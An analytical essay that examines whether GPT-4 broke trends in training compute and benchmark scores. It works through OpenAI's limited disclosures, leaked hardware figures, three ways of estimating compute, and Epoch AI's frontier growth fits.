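# Did GPT-4 break the trends in training compute and benchmark scores? The outside analyses

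## What GPT-4 was, and what counts as breaking a trend

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and spent about six months adjusting its behaviour before releasing it. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the launch that afternoon as the latest move in a heated contest among technology companies. GPT-4 scored well above earlier language models on most of the tests then in use, and outside analysts began to ask whether the jump was larger than the field's usual growth would have produced.

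They had to work without the most important number. OpenAI did not publish how much computation had gone into the model.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement that accompanied the release, outlines how the model was trained. GPT-4 learned to predict the next word of documents, using public internet text and licensed data, most of it from before September 2021. OpenAI then tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer a model towards the ones they prefer. The company had rebuilt its training software over two years and worked with Microsoft's Azure to design a supercomputer for the job.

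The technical report published the same day leaves out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training method and the make-up of its data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. OpenAI had disclosed more about GPT-3 three years earlier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count, number of layers and batch size, and includes an appendix on total compute.

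OpenAI gave dates for both the end of GPT-4's training (August 2022) and its release (March 2023), and the choice between them affects the result. If the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, roughly the rate that the research group Epoch AI has estimated, the trend line rises by a factor of 2.2 in those seven months. GPT-4's compute is therefore 2.2 times higher relative to the trend using the August 2022 date than using the March 2023 date.

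### The models in the comparison

Four earlier models keep coming up as baselines.

- GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. That made it ten times larger than any previous language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter works on every piece of text.
- Chinchilla (DeepMind, March 2022) has only 70 billion parameters, but DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. GPT-3 had 300 billion.
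- PaLM (Google, April 2022) has 540 billion parameters in its largest version. Google also trained versions with 8 and 62 billion.
- GPT-3.5 (OpenAI, early 2022) was, in OpenAI's words, a "test run" of the system that later trained GPT-4. The name covers several versions.

GPT-3.5 is GPT-4's closest relative and the natural comparison. It is also the most awkward one for questions about compute, because OpenAI never published the size or compute of either model. Anyone who compares GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 with the compute OpenAI added has to estimate the compute of both models.

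### The headline scores

Most of the argument depends on three tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and an answer counts if the code passes hidden tests. The Uniform Bar Exam is a licensing exam for American lawyers, marked out of 400. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 figures below come from OpenAI's technical report. The PaLM figures come from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which lists them beside the scores of Meta's own models.

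| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM (540 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five worked examples in the prompt | 86.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| HumanEval, no examples, one attempt | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% |
| Uniform Bar Exam, simulated | 298/400 (about 90th percentile) | 213/400 (about 10th percentile) | |

The blank marks a test without a PaLM score. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that the bar exam percentile is disputed because it depends on which test-takers GPT-4 is ranked against.

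The choice of baseline makes almost no difference on MMLU, where GPT-3.5 and PaLM are 0.7 points apart and GPT-4 is 16 or 17 points ahead of either. It matters much more on HumanEval, where GPT-4 is 19 points ahead of GPT-3.5 and 41 ahead of PaLM. Part of the gap with PaLM arises because Google built PaLM as a general model. Touvron and colleagues note that PaLM-Coder, a version with extra training on code, reached 36%. There are therefore at least two defensible estimates of how much GPT-4 improved at coding, even before accounting for compute.

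### Compute, loss and extrapolation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. The formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 67 times GPT-3's figure.

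Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit, and at a probability of one quarter it is 2 bits. Training reduces the average loss over a large body of text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects the two. The best-known one comes from the Chinchilla paper. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results to

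L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by finite training, and it shrinks as D grows. A developer has to split a fixed budget between N and D, and the fit implied that both should increase in about equal proportion as the budget grows. Most developers had been using nearly all of theirs to increase N.

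DeepMind tested that conclusion with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%, a gain of 7.6 points with no additional compute. This complicates any claim about what GPT-4 "should" have scored given its compute, because the score also depends on how the developer used that compute.

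Extrapolation means fitting a curve to earlier models and using it to predict the results of a later, larger one. This works well for loss because the reducible part (the part above E) tends to fall by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. In an invented example, if the reducible loss is 0.40 at 10²² FLOP and 0.30 at 10²³, each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75, so the forecast for 10²⁴ is 0.225. OpenAI used models trained the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on code of its own that it had kept out of the training data.

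That result shows that GPT-4's loss was on OpenAI's own trend, though it is sometimes taken to settle whether GPT-4 was on trend in general. The small models shared GPT-4's methods, so we cannot tell from the fit whether OpenAI's whole curve lay below those of other laboratories. OpenAI's chart also gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot work out the total from it.

Test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss because a score has a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%, and its slope changes between them. PaLM came in three sizes, each roughly eight or nine times larger than the one before. Touvron and colleagues list their MMLU scores as 25.4% for 8 billion parameters, which is at the level of guessing, 53.7% for 62 billion and 69.3% for 540 billion. Someone who had seen only the two smaller versions and expected the next step up to add another 28 points would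 have forecast 82% for the largest, 13 points too high.

### Three claims under one phrase

"GPT-4 broke the trend" can mean that OpenAI used more training compute than you would expect from the growth of earlier large runs. Testing this compute claim requires a compute estimate and a date, but no test scores.

Breaking a trend can also mean that GPT-4 scored higher than expected for its compute. Testing this score claim requires a curve of scores against compute, but not release dates.

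Breaking the trend can also mean that GPT-4 scored higher than people expected of any model by March 2023. The evidence for this claim is forecasts written beforehand, regardless of what the model cost to train.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the compute trend predicts that the largest training run in a certain month will use 100 units of compute, and that models trained with 100 units usually score 60% on a certain test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points. Now imagine three alternative scenarios, each with a different model released that month.

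| Invented model | Compute used (trend: 100) | Score | Score its compute predicts | Score people expected | The one claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 72% | compute |
| Birch | 100 | 66% | 60% | 72% | score |
| Cedar | 100 | 60% | 60% | 55% | expectation |

Alder used ten times more training compute than the trend predicted, and its score was normal for that much compute. Birch used the usual amount of compute and scored six points higher than usual, though forecasters had hoped for an even higher score. Cedar followed both trends, and it surprised people only because they had underestimated how far ordinary growth would go.

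A line of algebra ties the claims together. Write S for the model's score and F for the score people expected. Let C be the compute the developer used, C* the compute on the trend line at that date, and f the curve that turns compute into a predicted score. Then

S − F = [S − f(C)] + [f(C) − f(C*)] + [f(C*) − F]

The left side is the surprise. The first bracket is the residual on the score claim, the gap between the actual score and the score predicted from the model's compute. The second is the number of points that came from using more or less compute than the trend. The third is the forecasters' error about where the trend was heading. For Alder the sum is 0 + 10 − 12 = −2, and for Cedar it is 0 + 0 + 5 = 5. A surprise of a given size could come from any of the brackets, so we can't tell from its size alone which one is responsible.

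Actual forecasts for MMLU show how much the third bracket can matter. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score that any model would have reached by certain dates. Their average predictions, as reported by Hoffmann and colleagues, were 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. GPT-4 beat the June 2023 forecast by 23 points, three months early. But Chinchilla had already beaten that forecast in March 2022, fifteen months early, with no more compute than Gopher. Because the forecast had already proved too low a year before GPT-4 came out, GPT-4's margin over it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was special.

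Later expectations were more accurate. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly on a practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice part, and concluded that a language model would soon pass that part. Readers who agreed had little reason to be astonished when GPT-4 passed in March, though the margin may still have surprised them.

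The compute claim and the score claim also rest on the same estimate of C, and an error in it pushes them in opposite directions. If Alder's developer had kept the compute secret and outsiders had put it at 1,000 units, they would have found a run ten times above trend and a score with no residual. If the true figure was 500, the run was only five times above trend, and Alder scored three points above the 67% that the curve predicts. An estimate that is too high makes the developer appear to have used more compute, and to have used it less skilfully, than it did. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders had to rely on an estimate of this kind.

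## Estimating GPT-4's training compute from outside OpenAI

Outsiders can estimate the compute of an undisclosed training run in three ways. They can calculate how much computation the developer's chips could have done in the training time, count the operations needed to train a model of a given size on a given amount of text, or work backwards from the model's test scores. For GPT-4, the first two methods need facts that OpenAI did not disclose, and nearly everything outsiders know about those facts comes from one leak.

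### The SemiAnalysis leak

Patel and Wong (2023) described GPT-4's design in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published on 10 July 2023 for subscribers to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. They said they gathered the information from many sources. The details were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

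In this account, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Part of the network consists of 16 parallel blocks, called experts, with about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passes through only two of them. KDnuggets' *GPT-4 Details Leaked* (2023) adds about 55 billion parameters for attention, the mechanism that relates a token to the text before it. Every token uses these. The whole model therefore has 16 × 111 + 55 ≈ 1,830 billion parameters, usually rounded to 1.8 trillion. Each token uses only 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion of them, called the active parameters and usually rounded to 280 billion. The leak puts the training text at about 13 trillion tokens.

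According to circulating copies of the hardware figures, such as Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, training GPT-4 took a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of their peak speed.

### Multiplying out the hardware

The hardware method is a single product:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. A cluster of 25,000 therefore peaks at 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 34% utilisation, the middle of the leaked range, it performs about 2.65 × 10¹⁸. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

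Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory, wait for each other across the network, and break down. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. According to Metaverse Imagen's copy of the leak, GPT-4's utilisation was low partly because of frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model.

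The estimate is a product of its inputs, so errors in them compound. The table shows how much the result changes with different inputs. The last two rows replace the leaked utilisation with the ends of Epoch's typical range, and the third row also uses a lower chip count that SemiAnalysis gave a year later.

| Chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 90 | 32% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
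| 25,000 | 100 | 36% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 | 90 | 30% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 25,000 | 100 | 50% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

If the reported chip count and training duration are roughly right, GPT-4's training compute was between about 1.5 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the leaked utilisation figure is wrong.

### Counting the operations

The alternative is to ignore the chips and use the 6 × N × D approximation. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the active parameters, since an expert that a token never reaches does no arithmetic for it. With the leaked figures,

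C ≈ 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times too high.

According to the leak, the 13 trillion tokens include repeats, because OpenAI ran text through the model twice and code four times. An estimate of training compute should count the repeats, since processing a token again takes as much arithmetic as processing it the first time. The same total would overstate how much text OpenAI had collected.

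Where enough details exist, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to multiplying out hardware, because counting doesn't require guessing utilisation. It does require knowing the architecture, and the rumours about GPT-4's architecture differ. In June 2023, three weeks before the SemiAnalysis article, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. His total of 1.76 trillion parameters is close to SemiAnalysis's. But if two of those larger experts worked on each token, the active parameters would number 440 billion, and training on the same 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

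### Working back from test scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch infers a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, such as MMLU, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model with unknown compute, and uses the median of the results.

Epoch AI tested this method by hiding one known model at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the hidden model's training compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The method estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which actually used 3.8 × 10²⁵, and 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, nearly five times the true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

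These estimates can't be used to test whether a model's scores match its compute, because they are calculated from those scores. Suppose a curve predicts 60% on some test at 10²⁴ FLOP and ten more points for each tenfold increase. If a model with unknown compute scores 75%, its estimated compute is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The curve predicts 75% at that compute, so the residual is zero, as it would be for any other score. Taking the median estimate over many tests leaves some scatter, but this only shows which tests the model does relatively well on, not whether its scores are high or low overall for its compute. Epoch's documentation therefore tells users to leave such estimates out of any analysis of scores against compute.

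This problem affects several of the models that people later compared with GPT-4, but not GPT-4 itself, because Epoch estimated its compute from hardware and training duration. Epoch estimated the compute of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o from their test scores, so a line fitted to scores and compute that includes those models partly reproduces Epoch's own curves.

The method would also work poorly for GPT-4. Developers need less compute over time to reach the same score, and Epoch fitted its curves to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family of 2024. These curves would probably underestimate the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022.

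### How independent the estimates are

The hardware product and the operation count both come out at 2.2 × 10²⁵. There is a good chance that they are the same calculation, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm the figure.

Engineers normally calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations a model needs by the number the chips could have done at peak. Dividing 2.18 × 10²⁵ operations by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives 36% over 90 days and 32% over 100 days, which are the two ends of the leaked range. Whoever produced the range probably calculated it this way, in which case multiplying the hardware figures together only recovers the operation count used to produce them. The figures then provide only a weaker check, which is that the utilisation they imply is believable.

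A later SemiAnalysis article, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), is consistent with this. It repeated the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 90 to 100 days, but gave the number of A100s as about 20,000. With a fifth fewer chips, utilisation would have to be about 42% to reach the same total. That is still within the normal range, but it fits poorly with the earlier complaint that utilisation was extremely low. At the earlier 34%, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Patel and Nishball seem to have treated the total as more certain than the chip count.

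Other people have said things that fit the leak, and it is worth asking how each of them could have known.

Jensen Huang is the most promising source, because he is chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips. At the company's conference in March 2024, he said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*. He put the computation at 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 to 5 × 10²⁵, and said that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT model had taken "apparently" three to five months on 25,000 chips, which suggests that he was repeating what he had heard. He called his calculation "CEO math", and it was loose. He multiplied total parameters by tokens, leaving out the factor of six and making no allowance for inactive experts. For a model like the one in the leak, with 280 billion active parameters, those two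 omissions cancel almost exactly, since six times 280 billion is about 1.7 trillion. Even so, reaching 3 × 10²⁵ this way takes about 17 trillion tokens, and Huang had spoken of "several trillion".

Huang gave different numbers three months later, in a June 2024 speech at the Computex trade show that Chiang also transcribed. He described GPT-4 as having 2 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. Training on 8 trillion tokens with 280 billion active parameters would need only 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's remarks therefore support a model of nearly 2 trillion parameters but leave the compute uncertain by a factor of three or four.

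*Inflection-2.5* (2024), from Inflection AI, the start-up that built the chatbot Pi, states that the new model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute and that the company's first model had used about 4%. It gives no source for GPT-4's figure, which Inflection could have taken from SemiAnalysis's public estimate. Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, remarked the next day that he hadn't known the figure was public. Inflection had earlier reported about 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and if version 2.5 used the same amount, GPT-4 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection did not publish an absolute figure for version 2.5. Epoch AI instead used the ratio to estimate Inflection-2.5's compute from its own GPT-4 estimate. The result, 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seemed too low for a model that outperformed Inflection-2, so Epoch raised its figure to 10²⁵.

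Reported costs add less evidence about GPT-4's training compute than they appear to. The leak's cost of $63 million, spread over 25,000 chips and 95 days, is about $1.10 per chip-hour. It looks like a rental price multiplied by the same chip-hours, and in that case it can't corroborate them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates $40 million for the hardware's loss of value during the run plus energy, and $800 million for buying the hardware outright. Those figures also come from multiplying estimates of chips and chip-hours by prices.

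Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also gives about a hundredfold as OpenAI's usual step between whole-numbered generations. A hundred times GPT-3's compute is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But GPT-4 is one of the few steps that rule of thumb is based on, so the rule can hardly be evidence for GPT-4's figure.

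None of this is evidence against the leak. Several well-placed people repeated parts of it, and nobody with access contradicted its general scale. But when Hotz described his version, Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same and guessed that such information was "passed around". These people may therefore have been repeating the same rumours, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

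### Epoch's figure and its error bars

Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to its documentation, the estimate is based on secondhand reporting that allows a rough estimate of the hardware and training time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used Epoch's estimates in December 2025, with the same training time of 90 to 100 days.

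Epoch rates the certainty of its GPT-4 estimate differently in two places. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it labels GPT-4 "Low-precision", a better grade than the "Speculative" it gives to models such as Claude Opus 4. But its database documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of the estimates that typically count as speculative, which it defines as 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of about 31 in either direction. The factor is 10 for the next class up, "Likely", and 3 for the highest, "Confident".

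Taken literally, a factor of 31 means anything from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and both ends are hard to believe. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, and 25,000 A100s at 34% utilisation would have finished it in three days. OpenAI ran GPT-3.5 as a test of its new system in early 2022 and finished GPT-4 that August, so training took at most seven months. Reaching the high end in that time would have taken about 230,000 A100s, even at 50% utilisation. At the hardware price implied by Cottier and colleagues' figure of $800 million for 25,000 chips, those would have cost more than $7 billion.

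The bounds make more sense as a description of a category than as a calculation about GPT-4. The Decoder reports that Epoch's simulations of training hardware assumed a narrower range for GPT-4, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If the leaked chip count and duration are roughly right, the compute estimate is unlikely to be off by more than a factor of about two in either direction. If they are wrong, the seven months available still limit how high the figure can go. A cluster of 25,000 A100s running at half its peak for all seven months would have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

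### Are all FLOP equal?

Some critics object to FLOP as a unit. Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, but the results are less exact. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from before the release, notes that the A100's peak is 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers but only 19.5 trillion with ordinary 32-bit ones. On its successor, the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed. Two runs with the same FLOP count may therefore differ in what they cost and in how much the model learned from them.

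Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this. It counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the number format, and a combined multiply-and-add as two.

The convention distorts GPT-4's main comparisons only slightly. Patel and Nishball give GPT-4's format as BF16, which is 16-bit, and large developers had mostly moved to 16-bit arithmetic by the time of GPT-3. The objection applies more strongly to Inflection's ratio. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* reports that the company trained that model partly in 8-bit arithmetic. If it did the same for Inflection-2.5, "40% of the compute" compares different kinds of operation, and the share would be lower if the 8-bit operations were converted to 16-bit equivalents.

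The compute estimate implied by Huang's speech also depends on number format. He said that 8,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, could train the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in 90 days. At the H100 speeds and utilisation rates that Patel and Nishball give, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 4.3 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. The lower figure is close to SemiAnalysis's total, and the higher one is within Huang's range of 3 to 5 × 10²⁵.

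### The compute of the comparison models

GPT-4's compute matters here mainly as a multiple of other models' compute, so the quality of the other figures matters as well.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 67 times as much | OpenAI published the size and token count |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 36 times | DeepMind published the size and token count |
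| PaLM (540 billion) | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 times | Google published the size and token count |
| GPT-3.5 | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 times | Epoch AI's estimate; OpenAI published neither size nor token count |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – | Epoch AI's estimate from reported hardware and duration |

The compute figures for GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM are reliable because anyone can calculate them from the published parameter and token counts. PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, for example, give 6 × 540 × 10⁹ × 780 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Almost all the uncertainty in the ratio of GPT-4's compute to PaLM's comes from the GPT-4 estimate. If GPT-4 took between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it used between 6 and 14 times as much compute as PaLM.

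GPT-3.5's training compute is less certain. If OpenAI kept GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, Epoch's estimate implies about 2.5 trillion training tokens, eight times as many as GPT-3. That is possible, but OpenAI has said nothing to confirm it. If GPT-3.5 was closer to GPT-3 retrained on new software, with the same size and amount of text, its compute was about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 used about 67 times as much rather than 8. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could therefore be 0.9 or 1.8 orders of magnitude. A 16-point gain on MMLU is large for the smaller increase but much more ordinary for the larger one.

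## GPT-4's compute against Epoch AI's frontier trend

If the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Whether that broke a trend depends on how fast the largest training runs were already growing. In May 2024 Epoch AI estimated that growth at 4x to 5x a year, and GPT-4 was in line with that trend. Under other defensible baselines, GPT-4's compute was anywhere from a third of the trend value to eleven times the trend value.

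### How Epoch fitted the trend

Epoch keeps a database of notable AI models. A model qualifies if it has a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important, or has many users. By May 2024 the database held 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier.

To isolate the frontier, Epoch AI kept only the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

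log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here t is the release date in years, and compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. A slope of b = 0.6, for example, means compute grows about 4x a year.

In Epoch's fit, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth slowed during that period, and Epoch preferred an estimate of 4.2x a year since about 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. Training compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models, and 5.0x a year for the largest language models after mid-2020. Epoch summarised these rates as "4-5x" a year.

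Epoch's estimate of the long-run growth rate stayed between 5.2x and 5.4x a year whether it counted the top five models, the top 20 or any number in between. The choice to exclude two unusual models had a larger effect on the recent rate. Epoch's preferred fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems of 2017, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

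In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Filan asked Sevilla, Epoch's director, why the points lie near a line at all. Sevilla said that better hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and that most of the rest comes from extra spending. He guessed that developers raise their spending in steps because a run far larger than anything they have tried might fail and waste the money. If he is right, most companies would avoid the risk of a run far above trend.

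### Growing GPT-3 forward to March 2023

Epoch AI checked its growth rate by starting from GPT-3's training compute and predicting that of later models. Growth of 4x a year would put the largest model of March 2023 at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5x a year would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, rounded to 2 × 10²⁵, is between the two.

With less rounding, the two predictions are 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁵, because OpenAI released GPT-4 2.79 years after it published GPT-3. GPT-4's estimated compute is 1.4 times the first and three-quarters of the second. The growth rate that connects the two models exactly is

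(2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³)^(1/2.79) ≈ 67^0.358 ≈ 4.5x a year

An error in the GPT-4 estimate changes this rate by a smaller factor, because the error is spread over nearly three years. The leaked hardware figures allow a range of 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which gives a rate of 4.0x to 5.3x per year.

Growth of 4.5x a year was slow for OpenAI. Epoch AI's list of notable models puts GPT-2, released in February 2019, at about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 followed 15 months later with 165 times as much, a rate of more than 50x a year. OpenAI could grow that quickly because GPT-2 was small compared with the largest AI systems of its day. GPT-3 was not, so OpenAI could no longer grow by catching up.

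Epoch AI's test is partly circular because the 2024 fit includes GPT-4. One model among dozens can't move the slope far, but the fit also includes the large models that competitors built afterwards. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test using only data from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute had been growing 6.9x a year for frontier models and 3.2x a year for notable models in general. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives predictions of 6.9 × 10²⁵ and 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively, for March 2023.

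Epoch called this projection "reasonably consistent" with GPT-4's compute. It is, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom, so very different amounts of compute would also have fit. The two rates also describe different groups of models. GPT-4 was a frontier model, so 6.9x is the appropriate rate to compare it with. GPT-4 used less than a third of the compute projected at that rate, so by this comparison growth at the frontier slowed down.

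### The step up from PaLM

GPT-3 was almost three years old when GPT-4 came out, but Google had announced PaLM only 11 months earlier. GPT-4 used about 8.4 times as much compute as PaLM, which is equivalent to growth of 9.5x a year, roughly double the trend. Starting from PaLM, growth of 4x to 5x a year would give 0.9 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and GPT-4 used about twice that.

The two results are consistent because PaLM was below the trend line drawn from GPT-3. At growth of 4x to 5x a year, the largest model of April 2022 would have used 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴. The record for training compute had grown slowly for most of the time since GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute after 16 months. PaLM used nearly three times as much as Megatron-Turing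 NLG half a year later, and GPT-4 used eight times as much as PaLM.

The frontier fell behind the trend after GPT-3, and GPT-4 brought it back. Whether this counts as breaking the trend depends on whether the trend is seen as a fixed line that a lagging field should return to, or as a growth rate that applies from the field's current position. Epoch's test uses the fixed line. Someone planning in early 2022 would more naturally have started from the largest model then known, and would have underestimated GPT-4's compute.

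GPT-4's lead over its contemporaries was also unusually large. When GPT-3 appeared, it had 2.9 times the training compute of the next-largest model in Epoch AI's list. GPT-4 had almost eight times that of the next-largest, Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematics.

A comparison with the whole top ten makes GPT-4 look less exceptional. GPT-3 used about seven times the geometric mean training compute of the ten largest models at its release (GPT-3 included), and GPT-4 used about ten times the mean for its own ten. Three of GPT-4's ten are retrained versions of PaLM, and replacing them with the next three models on the list raises its ratio to about 15. Either way, GPT-4's ratio was higher than GPT-3's, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.

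### The slower trend of 2022

The best case that GPT-4 broke the compute trend comes from an analysis that some of the same researchers published a year before its release. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems and proposed that the largest ones had followed a separate trend since late 2015. Compute for these "large-scale" models doubled every 9.9 months, which means it grew 2.3x a year. Their fitted line reached 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022.

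Extending the line by 13 months, to March 2023, multiplies its value by 2.5, to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4's estimated compute is about 11 times that. If the growth started from GPT-3 instead of the fitted line, GPT-4's compute would be 6.4 times the projection, because GPT-3 was about 1.7 times the line's value.

There were already good reasons to distrust this trend before GPT-4, but anyone who did trust it should have been surprised by GPT-4, even allowing for any plausible error in the compute estimate.

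The large-scale trend was based on only 16 models. The 95% interval for its doubling time ran from 7.7 to 17.1 months, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparently slow growth might be noise. They chose the large-scale models by eye, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced the choice. PaLM, released less than two months after the paper, used 2.8 times the compute the trend line predicted.

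Another reason is that the Go systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than any other system in 2017, and very high points near the start of a period flatten the line fitted through it. Sevilla and colleagues reported that leaving the two out of a separate fit to record-setting models gave a faster growth rate. Epoch's figure for AlphaGo Zero has also changed greatly. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Lyzhov that put GPT-3's compute at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's more recent list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, perhaps because the new figure leaves out the simulated games.

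However, the 2022 forecast would still have been too low with a faster slope. In the faster of the paper's two fits to record-setting models, compute doubles every 7.5 months and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2022. GPT-4's compute is still six times what that fit gives for March 2023. The line was low as well as shallow because record compute had grown slowly after GPT-3.

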